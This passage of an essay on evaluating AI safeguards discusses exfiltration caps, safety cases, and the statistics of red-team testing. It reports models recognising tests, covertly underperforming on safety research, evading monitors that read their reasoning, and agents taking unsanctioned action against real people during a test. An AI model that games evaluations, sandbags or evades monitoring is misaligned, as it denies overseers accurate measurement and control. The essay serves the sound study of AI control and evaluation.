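The vaguer claim that a limit "improves security" is as hard to test as any opposing claim. Passengers on a ship with lifeboats have the same voyage as passengers on a ship without them, unless the ship sinks. Herley uses this example to show why a backup measure can be valuable even when it has no visible benefit. But a defender of a backup limit can make this argument every year, whether or not the limit would work.

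Herley proposes stating in advance the conditions under which a measure should make an observable difference. Here, a defender might predict that ten professionals with the source code and three months will not get a gigabyte past the cap unnoticed, and an objector might predict that they will. A trial with a dummy file could show which of them is wrong without causing harm. *Guarantees in Security* (2024) recommends that security claims develop in this way, through counterexamples, as the philosopher Karl Popper thought scientific theories should. The trial's result would apply only to attackers about as good as those ten people, but it would be more informative than further argument about what a capable optimiser could do.

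### When the model can recognise the test

Unlike a safe, an AI model can sometimes recognise that it is being tested. In some tests, developers give a model a chance to misbehave and see whether it does. A model that behaves well because it has recognised the test may behave differently elsewhere. Recognising the test matters less in a control evaluation, where the model is supposed to attack, but the result then depends on whether it tries as hard as it can.

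In October 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that in a replay of an earlier incident, newer Claude models attacked less than an older one and more often said they were in a test. Either better behaviour or better recognition of tests would explain the fall in attacks, and a tester can't easily separate the two.

OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) that its GPT-6 Astra model underperformed on some safety research without disclosing it. If a model made a real effort in only 300 of 3,000 test attacks, the defender would have only those 300 useful results, and the attacker's highest plausible chance of success would be 17% instead of 2%.

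Open refusal is less of a problem, because testers can see it and leave those attempts out of *n*. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) found no confirmed sabotage of safety research by four models, though some of them often refused the tasks. That result is again a count of zero, and it covers only sabotage that the testers could recognise.

Developers can check a red-team model's effort by hiding gaps of known difficulty in the limit. If the model finds only 12 of 20 hidden gaps that a competent professional would find, its failure to find others is much weaker evidence that none exist. Developers can also give the same task to human experts or to an unrelated model. Neither check is conclusive. For example, a model that recognises the planted gaps could report only those.

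More realistic tests give better estimates but are more dangerous. AISI tests models with access to the open internet and some safety filters off, to find out what they can do. According to its *Incident Report* (2026), its security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems during a routine test on 28 July 2026, and discovered that AI agents had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. The monitoring worked this time, but one detection doesn't give a value for *d* without a count of the attempts that nobody noticed.

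Tests can also miss failures that appear only in long use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that the company trained for long-running tasks and released to a limited group of its staff. They saw failures that pre-deployment tests had missed, so OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures and added monitoring before it restored limited access. Learning from use in this way makes sense for harm that builds up slowly or that staff can undo, but not for one-shot harm, where the developer has to prevent the first failure.

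### How developers argue that a model would not succeed

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Operators of nuclear plants and oil rigs have long had to write them. A safety case for an AI model might argue that the model can't do serious harm, that it isn't inclined to, or that the safeguards would stop it if it tried. Only the argument about safeguards needs values for *s* and *d*. In their public statements in 2026, AI developers often rely on the argument about inclination as well.

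In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI acknowledged that, under adversarial conditions, models of this class could evade the monitors that read their reasoning. It added that these findings came largely from tests in which it had told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra was less likely overall than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. In Astra's system card, which describes the model's risks and test results, OpenAI concluded that it needs ways of auditing models that don't rely on reading their reasoning.

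The margin in that argument is a comparison with an older model, and a new model that is less inclined to attack can still be more dangerous if its attacks are harder to detect. Suppose the new model is half as likely as the old one to start an attack, but *d* has fallen from 5% to 0.5%. With *s* at 0.1%, an attack by the old model had a 2% chance of success and one by the new model has a 17% chance. Even though it is half as likely to attack, the new model is about four times as dangerous. These figures are invented, but a developer would need real ones to show that the lower inclination to attack outweighs the loss of detection.

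Anthropic made a similar argument after Claude models took harmful actions in cybersecurity tests. It considered such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told Claude to carry out a cyberattack, and said that the safeguards in its products would add a layer of defence missing from the tests. It also reported that Claude never tried to conceal evidence of its actions. This is reassuring about those models, but detection rates from such incidents would overstate the chance of catching a model that did try to hide its actions. The extra layer also multiplies the protection only if it doesn't fail for the same reasons as the others.

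Outside reviewers have had trouble checking such claims. Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, tested Astra before its release. It concluded that the results were less reliable because the model often recognized tests, according to the AI news site Transformer. Astra may have recognized tests more often than Apollo could see, because it writes down less of its reasoning than earlier models did. A cap on outgoing data works whether or not anyone can read a model's reasoning, so as monitoring gets weaker, safety cases will have to rely more on limits that make *s* small.

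A safety case can also be wrong as a whole. Suppose 30,000 failed attacks and a *d* of 5% put the attacker's chance of success at no more than 0.2%. Suppose there is also a 5% chance that the testers were too weak for their failures to be evidence of safety, and that a real attacker would then succeed half the time. The overall chance of success is then up to about 2.7%, and nearly all of it comes from doubt about the testers. Another 300,000 attacks by the same people would hardly reduce it, so the developer would do better to spend the money on a stronger red team.
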